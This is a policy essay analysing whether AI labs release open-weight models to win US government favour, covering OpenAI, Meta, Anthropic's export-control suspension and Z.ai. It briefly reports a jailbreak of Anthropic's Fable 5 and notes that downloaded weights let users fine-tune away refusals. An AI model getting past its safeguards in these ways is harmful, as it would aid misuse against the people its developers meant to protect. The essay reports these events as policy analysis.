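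A company's statements about its motives are weak evidence, because it can easily claim motives it doesn't have. But a reason that a lab gives to customers and journalists as well as officials is more believable than one it gives only to officials.

A lab may also ask the government for something while announcing a release, which suggests that it expects the release to help its case. This evidence is weaker if the lab was already making the same request when it had nothing to release.

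The quality of an open model is a rough measure of how much the lab gave up by releasing it. A lab that publishes its best model and loses a lot of sales, with no commercial gain to expect, must want something else, possibly favour in Washington. Giving away a second-tier model costs so little that a modest commercial benefit is enough to explain it.

Another kind of evidence is what the company received from the government. This is better evidence of whether seeking goodwill works than of whether the lab sought it, since a company can court officials and get nothing. But if other labs see that nobody ever gets anything, their motive to seek goodwill should weaken.

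### OpenAI and gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then released no open language model for six years. One reason it gave, according to *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025), was that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own models. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session quoted by Willison that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not OpenAI's highest priority. He said this six months before the White House published its support for open models.

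On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), who ran the company's global affairs, asked for protection from state AI laws, noting that state legislators had already proposed 781 AI-related bills that year. He also asked the government to let American labs train on copyrighted material, let more countries friendly to the US buy American AI, speed up infrastructure construction, and use more AI itself.

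Lehane proposed an exchange in which AI companies would voluntarily give the federal government information and access to their systems, and Washington would shield them from state rules on the security of frontier models. Open weights were not part of that exchange. He discussed them in the part on exports, where he argued that making open models available to developers in friendly countries would strengthen America's advantage. He called open versus closed models "a false choice" because the country needed both. He asked that controls on weights, "if any", balance protecting American intellectual property with getting American models adopted ahead of Chinese ones.

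Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observes that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek's R1 to justify policies they had been lobbying for before the Chinese company was widely known. OpenAI would presumably have asked for freedom to train on copyrighted work whether or not it ever released another open model.

On 31 March, eighteen days after the submission, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model with reasoning capabilities within months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). His colleagues gave different explanations. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that "U.S.-led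 democratic AI" needed a balance of open and closed models to prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian AI. Each explanation suited the speaker's job, and both could be true.

People in the industry mostly gave Goldman commercial explanations. Naveen Rao of Databricks, a data and AI company, said an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who don't want to use ChatGPT or its API, such as a manufacturer that wants AI in machines with no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, thought it would let OpenAI serve a whole project, including the parts that must run in the customer's own building, without another company's model. Rao warned that OpenAI would lose "influence, goodwill, and community innovation" if it neglected open models, but he meant developers' goodwill. He also thought the company was "talking out of both sides", since it still described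 open models as dangerous.

Altman announced the open model in March 2025, almost four months before the Action Plan, so OpenAI was not responding to the plan. It could still have had a political motive, because Lehane was trying to influence the plan at the time and could have pointed to the coming model. But OpenAI could not have been sure that the White House would like it, since the plan's support for open models surprised observers.

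OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, 13 days after the Action Plan, but the timing was partly accidental. The company had planned to publish the model before the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*, but Altman delayed it because his researchers had made unexpected progress and wanted more time. On the original schedule, the model would have come out about a month before the plan.

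OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published on the day of the release, praised the plan and said the models were designed "to align with US policy priorities". It called AI models "a form of soft power" and argued that the country with the most widely adopted models sets the standards that others follow. It also argued that a strong open model would give "swing states", meaning countries that might choose either American or Chinese technology, an incentive to build on democratic technology.

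OpenAI had announced gpt-oss in March and hoped to finish it by June, so it can't have designed the model around a document from late July. The sentence about policy priorities is better evidence of how OpenAI wanted officials to see the model than of why it built the model.

Altman told journalists at a media briefing that month that without OpenAI's release, most of the world would have ended up building on Chinese open models, according to NDTV, citing CNBC. He said this was "a factor in our decision, for sure", though not the only one. His answer supports a political reading and a commercial one equally well, because American officials don't want the world to build on Chinese models and OpenAI doesn't want to lose developers to them. The goodwill argument also requires that OpenAI expected officials to reward it for keeping developers off Chinese models, but Altman described a competitive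 threat.

OpenAI also gave up little by releasing the models. Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* reports that the larger of the two, gpt-oss-120b, handled only text and performed at or near the level of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The company was about to release GPT-5. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis noted that OpenAI had built gpt-oss only from publicly known components (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Competitors could therefore study the weights without learning the methods behind OpenAI's best models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described gpt-oss as "complementary" to the products the company sells. The release also widened OpenAI's distribution immediately, because Axios notes that Amazon could offer its cloud customers an OpenAI model for the first time.

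OpenAI counted governments among the intended customers for gpt-oss. It made the model part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps allied governments build AI infrastructure, and recommended it for places where data must stay in the country. A ministry that starts with a free model on its own machines might later buy from OpenAI. Offering the model this way is a way to win a government's goodwill, but it is also ordinary marketing, and it is aimed mostly at governments other than the US government.

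$B$ was therefore probably larger than $L$ for gpt-oss, and OpenAI would probably have released a similar model even under a White House with no opinion on the subject. OpenAI was negotiating with the administration over state laws, copyright and exports, so it must have noticed the additional political benefit. That benefit could have helped Altman persuade the colleagues who disagreed with him in January, though nobody has produced evidence that it did. There are clear signs of a political motive in how OpenAI presented gpt-oss, but only faint signs that it influenced the decision to release the model.

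### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

The goodwill argument is a poor fit for most of Meta's history of open releases. Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, when the US government had no policy of encouraging open weights. *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (Zuckerberg, 2024) presented Llama 3.1 405B as "the first frontier-level open source AI model" in July 2024, while the Biden administration was still considering whether to restrict such releases. NTIA published its advice against restrictions a week later. Zuckerberg may have hoped to influence that debate, but Meta had already been publishing models for well over a year and had commercial reasons to do so.

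In July 2025, one week after the White House published the Action Plan, Zuckerberg signalled that Meta would probably no longer open all of its best models (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark but not its weights. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto*, a commentary on his later essay, said Meta appeared to have abandoned open models in favour of proprietary ones.

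Meta's shift away from open models is probably the best evidence against the goodwill argument. Meta already had a reputation for openness and a large community of Llama developers, so it could have pleased the administration just by continuing to release open models. Instead, it became more closed just as the government first asked for more openness. Zuckerberg may have valued the White House's approval in those months, but not enough to outweigh his reasons for keeping Muse Spark closed.

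Meta then reversed itself on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* as Meta's most advanced model on the market.

Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that the main danger of superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity) is that a few institutions might control it. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as more worried about centralization than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. He writes that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he thinks a single attacker with a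 superintelligent tool could break into almost anything, whereas wide access would let everyone repair their systems. Open models are one way to spread the technology, and Zuckerberg announces that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new AI division is up and running.

Much of the essay is about what Washington should do. Zuckerberg complains that American labs face restrictions on training data that foreign labs don't, and asks the government to reduce them. He wants it to protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He also asks it not to restrict foreign open models, to make it easier to build power plants and data centres, and to keep the export controls on chips, which he credits with slowing foreign labs.

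He also opposes delays. "Any policy that slows American model releases -- even by a month" could put American leadership at risk, he writes, because competitors copy each advance within months and a lead of two months is already very valuable. But if American labs ever extend their lead by more than a few months, he allows that taking longer to deal with new risks might be safer.

He offers the government earlier access instead of a fixed review before release. Labs would give it intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and lend engineers to help officials find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. The government might also have "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. He lists the models Meta will distribute around the world, "including open source models", among the company's contributions to American leadership.

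The essay comes closer to the goodwill argument than anything OpenAI published in 2025. Zuckerberg presents open releases as a service to the country and, a few paragraphs later, tells the government what it must change if it wants more of them. Nolan suggests that Meta hoped its commitment to openness would give it "a political argument for user and government support".

Most of the requests would also help Meta with its closed models. Looser rules on training data would help a lab train any model, though an open model is a more attractive example to show officials. The request on distillation suits Meta because it is behind and has more to learn from the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than they have to learn from Meta's. Meta's products would also benefit if the government stopped delaying releases.

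Zuckerberg's argument against restricting foreign open models doesn't fit this pattern, because a restriction would have removed Meta's strongest competitors in open weights. A company that only wanted protection would have supported the restriction. He may have feared that restricting Chinese weights would set a precedent for restricting American ones, or he may have meant what he wrote about centralization.

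There were reasons to be sceptical about the rest. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", though advertising pays for Meta's computing and had brought the company $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company. The hack probably did not prompt the essay, since Zuckerberg had already made the same case in the *Wall Street Journal* in July.

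### Why Meta changed its mind

The White House had favoured open models since July 2025. Its preference was the same when Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and when Meta promised in August to open Muse Spark 1.2, so that preference can't explain why Meta changed course.

At least three things changed. In June the government began to delay advanced American models, which made its goodwill more useful to any lab preparing a release. In July Moonshot published Kimi K3, which made Chinese open models look stronger than ever and left an obvious opening for a leading American one. Meanwhile Meta's new AI division had settled in, which is Zuckerberg's own explanation. The first change would support the goodwill argument, while the others are commercial or practical. Nolan adds another commercial reason, which is that Meta needed to regain momentum and reassure its investors after its recent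 models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Meta kept its promise on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after making it. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that anyone could download the weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the model Zuckerberg had promised, under a new name. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta says it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training because the weights would be open.

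Meta addressed this announcement to developers, and it contains hardly any politics apart from the "US" in the title. It doesn't mention China, the Action Plan or Zuckerberg's requests. The licence doesn't look like an attempt to please Washington either. Meta released the weights under its own Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that others can't. OpenAI had used the more permissive Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss. Meta's conditions make more sense for a company protecting its revenue than for one that mainly wants the widest possible adoption of an American model, as the White House does.

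Still, Meta gave up more than OpenAI had, because it published its flagship, or something very close to it, instead of a model one tier down. It had less business to lose than a leader would have, since customers willing to pay for the best model were mostly going to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google anyway. This is the follower's position that Toner described, and it gives a company commercial reasons to publish a strong model.

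Meta's release is therefore the best evidence so far that labs release open models to win government goodwill, though it is moderate evidence. It met the published criteria for the State of AI prediction: it came from a large lab, the model was plausibly near the frontier, and Meta publicly justified it by appealing to American leadership. Meta also made specific requests to the government alongside the release. But Meta's retreat from openness in 2025 and early 2026 suggests that political favour was never enough by itself. It probably mattered in August 2026 because the commercial case was already nearly strong enough.

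### Nvidia, Reflection AI and Anthropic

Nvidia's Nemotron releases are weak evidence that the company wants to please officials. It would benefit greatly from goodwill in Washington, because export controls determine where it can sell its best chips. But free models also help sell those chips, so Nvidia would probably publish Nemotron anyway.

Reflection AI's motives are harder to judge than OpenAI's or Meta's, because its whole pitch is openness and it has no closed models to compare with what it releases. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion, from backers that included Nvidia and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The State of AI Report says it brands itself as America's open frontier lab and a Western answer to DeepSeek. This patriotic branding may have been meant for investors as much as for officials. An investor who believes that Washington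 will support American open models has a reason to fund a company that makes them, whether or not the company has asked Washington for anything. When Benaich's team counted Reflection towards its prediction, it cited the company's commitment to open weights but did not cite a model.

Anthropic is a counter-example to the goodwill explanation. Nolan lists it with OpenAI and Google among the companies that generally keep their most advanced models closed, yet it had as much reason as any lab to want better relations with the government. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that Anthropic abruptly disabled its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after an export control order of 12 June 2026. If an open release were an easy way to win favour, Anthropic would have had good reason to make one that summer.

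A large $L$ is enough to explain why Anthropic kept its best models closed. Benaich puts Anthropic first on a widely used index of model capability, and a leader that earns most of its money by selling access would lose more by publishing its best model than any plausible government favour could make up for. Safety concerns may be a further reason not to publish. The case therefore shows that there is a limit to what Anthropic will give up for goodwill, not that it is indifferent to what officials think. Google similarly keeps its Gemini models closed and publishes a smaller family called Gemma, and it was already doing so before the Action Plan.

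### What did goodwill buy?

OpenAI got some of what it had asked for in March 2025. Lehane had put protection from state AI laws first among his requests, and that December President Trump issued an order against such laws that used lawsuits and pressure on funding, according to the State of AI Report. In another submission to the White House in October, OpenAI (2025) welcomed Department of Energy steps to remove obstacles to building power infrastructure for AI.

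The administration's support for fewer state rules and more power plants should not be credited to gpt-oss. Lehane made his requests before Altman had announced an open model, and the administration had its own reasons to want both policies. They also help companies that have never published a frontier model's weights, including Anthropic.

If the government rewards the whole industry for open models, each lab would rather let a competitor give its model away and then share the reward. Goodwill therefore gives a lab a reason to release a model only if it expects something for itself, such as a contract, a faster approval or a sympathetic hearing when it gets into trouble. Such favours are much harder to see from outside than industry-wide rewards, and officials have good reason not to publicise them.

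The best opportunity to see whether goodwill benefits a lab came in June 2026. OpenAI had published gpt-oss ten months earlier, praised the Action Plan and told the White House that its models served American policy. The government nevertheless asked it to delay GPT-5.6 because of national security concerns. OpenAI complied and launched the model publicly on 9 July. It was arguably treated more lightly than Anthropic, which had made no comparable open release and had to disable models that people were already using. But the companies and their models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that goodwill helped OpenAI.

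Washington exempted American open models from its 2026 safety review. The exemption applies to any American lab that publishes its weights, including one that officials dislike. Avoiding the review therefore gives labs a reason to release models that has little to do with goodwill.

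## What can a government do to make a lab release or withhold its weights?

American officials can restrict a model's export, choose whose models to buy, fund open development, or ask a company to delay a release. So far they have been much more successful at getting labs to withhold models than to release them.

### Export rules and published weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods, and anyone who exports a controlled item may need a licence. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A lab may therefore need a licence to share controlled technology with its own foreign researchers.

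Unclassified software or technology stops being subject to the US Export Administration Regulations once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Posting it on a public website is enough. Weights posted on Hugging Face under a permissive licence appear to qualify, though weights under a licence that stopped people from sharing the files might not.

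The exemption does not cover some encryption software, or files that someone can feed straight into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun. These exceptions are narrow, but they show that Commerce can keep controlling a particular kind of file even after it is on the internet. Commerce could presumably try the same with model weights.

Such a control would be hard to enforce. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, a commentary written after the release of DeepSeek's R1, argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. People the control was meant to exclude could still get a copy through an intermediary or by theft. The commentary recommends assessing each model's risks instead and reserving the most dangerous models for vetted researchers. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and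 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

A week before Biden left office, his officials issued an export rule for model weights that exempted published ones. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS reasoned that weights are the valuable part of a model, because rivals can often find its general design and supporting code in public or work them out. A company would need a licence to send controlled weights to any country, and officials would consider the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. The rule also covered certain weights that companies produced abroad with advanced chips based on American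 technology.

According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control initially applied to models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights to any country not under an arms embargo. Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, even if their training had passed the threshold, since there was little point in restricting a model when rivals could download its equal. Each time somebody published a better open model, even in China, American companies would therefore have gained the right to export weaker closed ones freely.

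Under this rule, a lab could avoid the licensing system by publishing its weights. But a lab that sells access to its models would have had little reason to do so, since it would have given up its main source of income just to avoid applying for licenses. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the exemption for published weights to the fact that nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

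Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May 2026 legal decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concludes that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. In a mid-year review, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The only American export control written for model weights was therefore still law that summer, although Commerce had told its staff not to enforce it and commentators often describe it as rescinded.

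### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

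The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Reddie reports that an Amazon researcher found one in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, told officials about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said it could help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

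Anthropic said that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that experts already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before Fable's launch, testers including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but said that this order did not meet that standard.

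The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, while Mythos 5 at first went only to American organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

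The order lasted 18 days, and by the end Commerce had obtained promises about models Anthropic hadn't yet released. Commerce had this bargaining power because Anthropic ran its models on computers it controlled and could switch them off. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the same order could have shut down the company's own service but not the copies other people were running.

### Is using a model an export?

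Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. Commerce had used an "is informed" notice, which tells one company in writing that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The notice takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had used such notices before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

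Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the order doubtful. Commerce cited a provision about military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted people from everywhere and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models had. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Even if that power covers the models, a user who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In 2016 it wrote that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

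Commerce could reply that enough of a model's answers amount to the technology, because a foreign lab can use them to distil the model, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. The essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter more for an AI model.

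Rozenshtein takes the government's position more seriously, calling the legal framework "facially plausible". He suggests that some individual answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to develop equipment for a cyberattack. But Commerce had restricted the models as a whole, so it would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

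The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Commerce would have a much better legal case for controlling the weights themselves. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item", and the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release. A lab that ignored a letter from Commerce and sent unpublished weights to a data centre abroad could therefore face legal trouble.

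It is less clear whether Commerce could use such a letter to stop a lab from publishing. The regulations cover the weights while they are on the lab's computers, but not once the public can download them. The lab could also raise the free-speech argument that NTIA heard in 2024. Few companies would want to be the first to test this in court, especially over a model that earns them nothing directly.

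A control on weights can hurt a lab even if its customers never notice, because some of its own researchers would need licences. Rozenshtein points out that this requirement might exclude the people needed to fix a model's safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that as many as 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the labs' engineers. That overstates the effect, since the rules don't treat citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born. But even a much smaller group could include people a lab can't easily replace.

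### Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai began offering a new model, GLM-5.2, to subscribers of its coding service. It published the weights under the MIT licence three days later, on 16 June (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Several accounts confuse the two dates and say that Z.ai released an open model the day after the order. The difference matters a little, because for those three days GLM-5.2 was available only through Z.ai, much as Fable had been available only through Anthropic.

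Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release a response to the American order and say that Z.ai marketed the model on access without borders. They also mention an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a day later, and a Japanese lab that advertised its product as free of "the risk of export controls". The order may well have prompted the advertising, but it can't have prompted the development of the models, because a model with 753 billion parameters can't be trained and tested overnight. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert observes that a Saturday launch was unusual and suggests that Z.ai was exploiting another grievance against Anthropic, about hidden safeguards that affected AI researchers. The order seems to have changed the release date and the marketing at most.

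It also left Z.ai's model without its strongest competitor for a time. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability, against 44 for the next-best open models. Most hosts charged $4.40 per million tokens of output for it, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. Lambert thought a cheap and capable coding model would put serious pressure on closed labs' prices, and called keeping Fable off the market at the same time "a severe economic dagger".

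Commerce had no comparable way to stop GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* describes Z.ai as a blacklisted company that had purportedly trained the model entirely on Chinese-made Huawei chips. If so, American chip restrictions had not prevented it either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reports, but sanctioning a developer doesn't delete the copies people have already made. Just Security has published a warning that if Washington shut down American open-weight development, it would probably push the world towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress.

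The episode made it riskier for an American lab to offer only a closed model. Officials could take the product off the market in an afternoon, and some of its customers would try an open alternative before it came back. That might encourage a lab to release an open model so that developers could keep using its technology if the government interrupted its main service. It doesn't give the lab a strong reason to release its best model, because the lab would then permanently lose the same customers it was trying to avoid losing for a few weeks.

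### The Pentagon and usage policies

A government can also use its power as a customer. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models, then designated it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in court in June. When Commerce issued its export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the order proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out of its building "forever".

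In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation recorded as news of the designation was breaking, Ball described a threat more serious than the lost contract, which was to bar military contractors from any commercial relationship with Anthropic. Under such a ban, Nvidia could not sell Anthropic chips and Amazon could not provide it with cloud services, since both work for the military. Ball did not believe the government had the legal power to go that far. But a lab that depends on a few large suppliers would have to take even an unlawful threat seriously, at least until a judge stopped it.

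The dispute over usage would hardly arise with an open model. An agency that uses a closed model sends each request to the vendor's system or runs the model elsewhere under a contract with the vendor. The vendor can set a usage policy, change it later, train the model to refuse certain tasks and end the service if the customer breaks the rules. An agency that downloads weights under Apache 2.0 or MIT doesn't need the developer's continuing permission. It can run the model on a classified network, where the developer sees nothing, and fine-tune away unwanted refusals. Some custom licences forbid particular uses, and those terms would still apply, but a developer would struggle to detect a violation on a secret military system.

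This makes open models attractive to the Pentagon, but it can influence a lab in either direction. A company that doesn't want to argue with the department about what its model may do could publish the weights and let the department decide. But if a company cares about those limits, it has a strong reason to withhold the weights, since that is its only practical way to enforce a policy. Lambert told Ball that some people feared the department could simply take an open model and use it for any purpose.

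Ball expected the dispute to help open models in the long run. He said foreign governments already feared that an American president might switch off public services that depended on American closed models, and that American companies might now start to worry too. He called open weights "the insurance policy" against government control of AI. By July, when he worked for OpenAI, he was describing them as a drag on investment. His emphasis had changed markedly, but the two views are compatible, and he had already told Lambert that he thought a world of commoditized models would be bleak.

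The military would still have to accept a weaker model. Both men thought at the time that the best closed models were pulling ahead. Lambert added that weights alone were becoming less useful, because a system as good as Anthropic's Claude also needs tools, surrounding software and engineers who know how to set it all up. A purchase also may not reward the developer. An agency can download a permissively licensed model for free and pay a contractor to install it, so procurement gives a lab a reason to publish only if the lab itself can sell installation, support or hardware.

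### Public money for open models

Governments can pay for open models instead of relying on companies to release them. The largest American example so far is the $152 million for Ai2, about half of it public money and the rest from Nvidia, which was a significant sum for a non-profit. Lambert, who still worked there in early 2026, told Ball that Ai2 had budgets of roughly a hundred million dollars and could train decent models, but that his work was "totally falling behind the frontier".

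Lambert's *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published in Interconnects the same month as the grant, had renamed his American DeepSeek Project the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project. It calls for at least one American lab, and preferably several, to train open models on 10,000 or more leading-edge chips. It repeats his objection to spreading computing across many small projects. Lambert thought a team of fifty to a few hundred people could do the work. He also warned against the often quoted figure of $5 million for training DeepSeek's V3, which leaves out much of the cost of developing a model.

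The proposal gives no price in dollars, but a rough estimate is possible. In his conversation with Ball, Lambert guessed that running a very large open model might take eighty nodes of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $100,000 a day. A node normally holds eight chips, so that comes to about $156 per chip per day. At that rate, 10,000 chips would cost about $570 million a year, and the $152 million for Ai2 would pay for a little over three months. If a lab could rent chips for $2 an hour each, which is a low assumption, they would cost about $175 million a year and the money would last about ten months. Neither estimate includes salaries or data.

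So the grant was probably too small to fund even one of the labs Lambert had in mind for a full year, and it was not an attempt to match a frontier company's spending. It could still be good value for science, because Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as its weights.

Paying a frontier company to publish would cost more still. The lab in the earlier example would lose $500 million in fees by releasing its model and gain $80 million of other business. The government would have to offer more than $420 million for the release to make commercial sense, and pay again for the next model. A non-profit such as Ai2 has no fees to lose, so all the money goes into making something new. Public funding is therefore better suited to creating open labs than to paying closed ones to release their models.

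The money doesn't all have to come from one government. Lambert suggested philanthropists or a group of large companies that each pay a few million dollars because they want an open model to exist. Ball added sovereign wealth funds and pension funds. He thought a global consortium would be bad for the world, but believed the government's treatment of Anthropic had made one more likely.

### Requests from the White House

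Two weeks after the export order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in response to a government request, not an order. According to Quartz (2026), the request came from the White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy. Altman told his staff that the model would go to 20 partners at first and that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback.

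OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It agreed anyway because it considered a short delay "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a general launch, which took place two days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

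The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted", an official said in Axios' *Scoop*. The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary pre-release testing of advanced models and barred any mandatory licence. OpenAI could therefore legally have launched the model to everyone on 26 June.

In practice, a company has to consider what might happen if it refuses. Suppose that complying with a request costs a lab $c$, that a formal order would cost it $D$, and that it puts the chance of such an order after a refusal at $p$. If nothing else is at stake, it should comply when

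$$c < p \times D$$

In a hypothetical case where a two-week delay costs $30 million and an order would cost $300 million, the lab should agree to the delay once it thinks the chance of an order is greater than one in ten. The lab had just seen Commerce take a competitor's two best models off the market with a single letter, so a one-in-ten chance would have seemed plausible.

The order can put pressure on a lab even if its legal basis is weak. A lawsuit can easily outlast the few months in which a frontier model earns most of its return, so Commerce could lose in court and still have cost the lab most of that money. Winning might also hurt the lab, because it has to deal with the same officials over its next model, its data centres and its government contracts.

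But OpenAI may not have been acting out of fear. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution, since GPT-5.6 was its most capable model yet at finding and exploiting software flaws. Still, Altman discussed the launch with Lutnick two days before the preview began, and he must have known what Lutnick could do, since Lutnick's department had restricted Anthropic.

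Critics object mainly to the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Ball complained that the system had no consistent rules and no firm limits on the state's power. A company that officials dislike could wait longer than one they favour, and it would have no published standard to appeal to. Officials' goodwill would therefore be valuable to a lab, and outsiders would find it nearly impossible to tell whether a lab had earned it.

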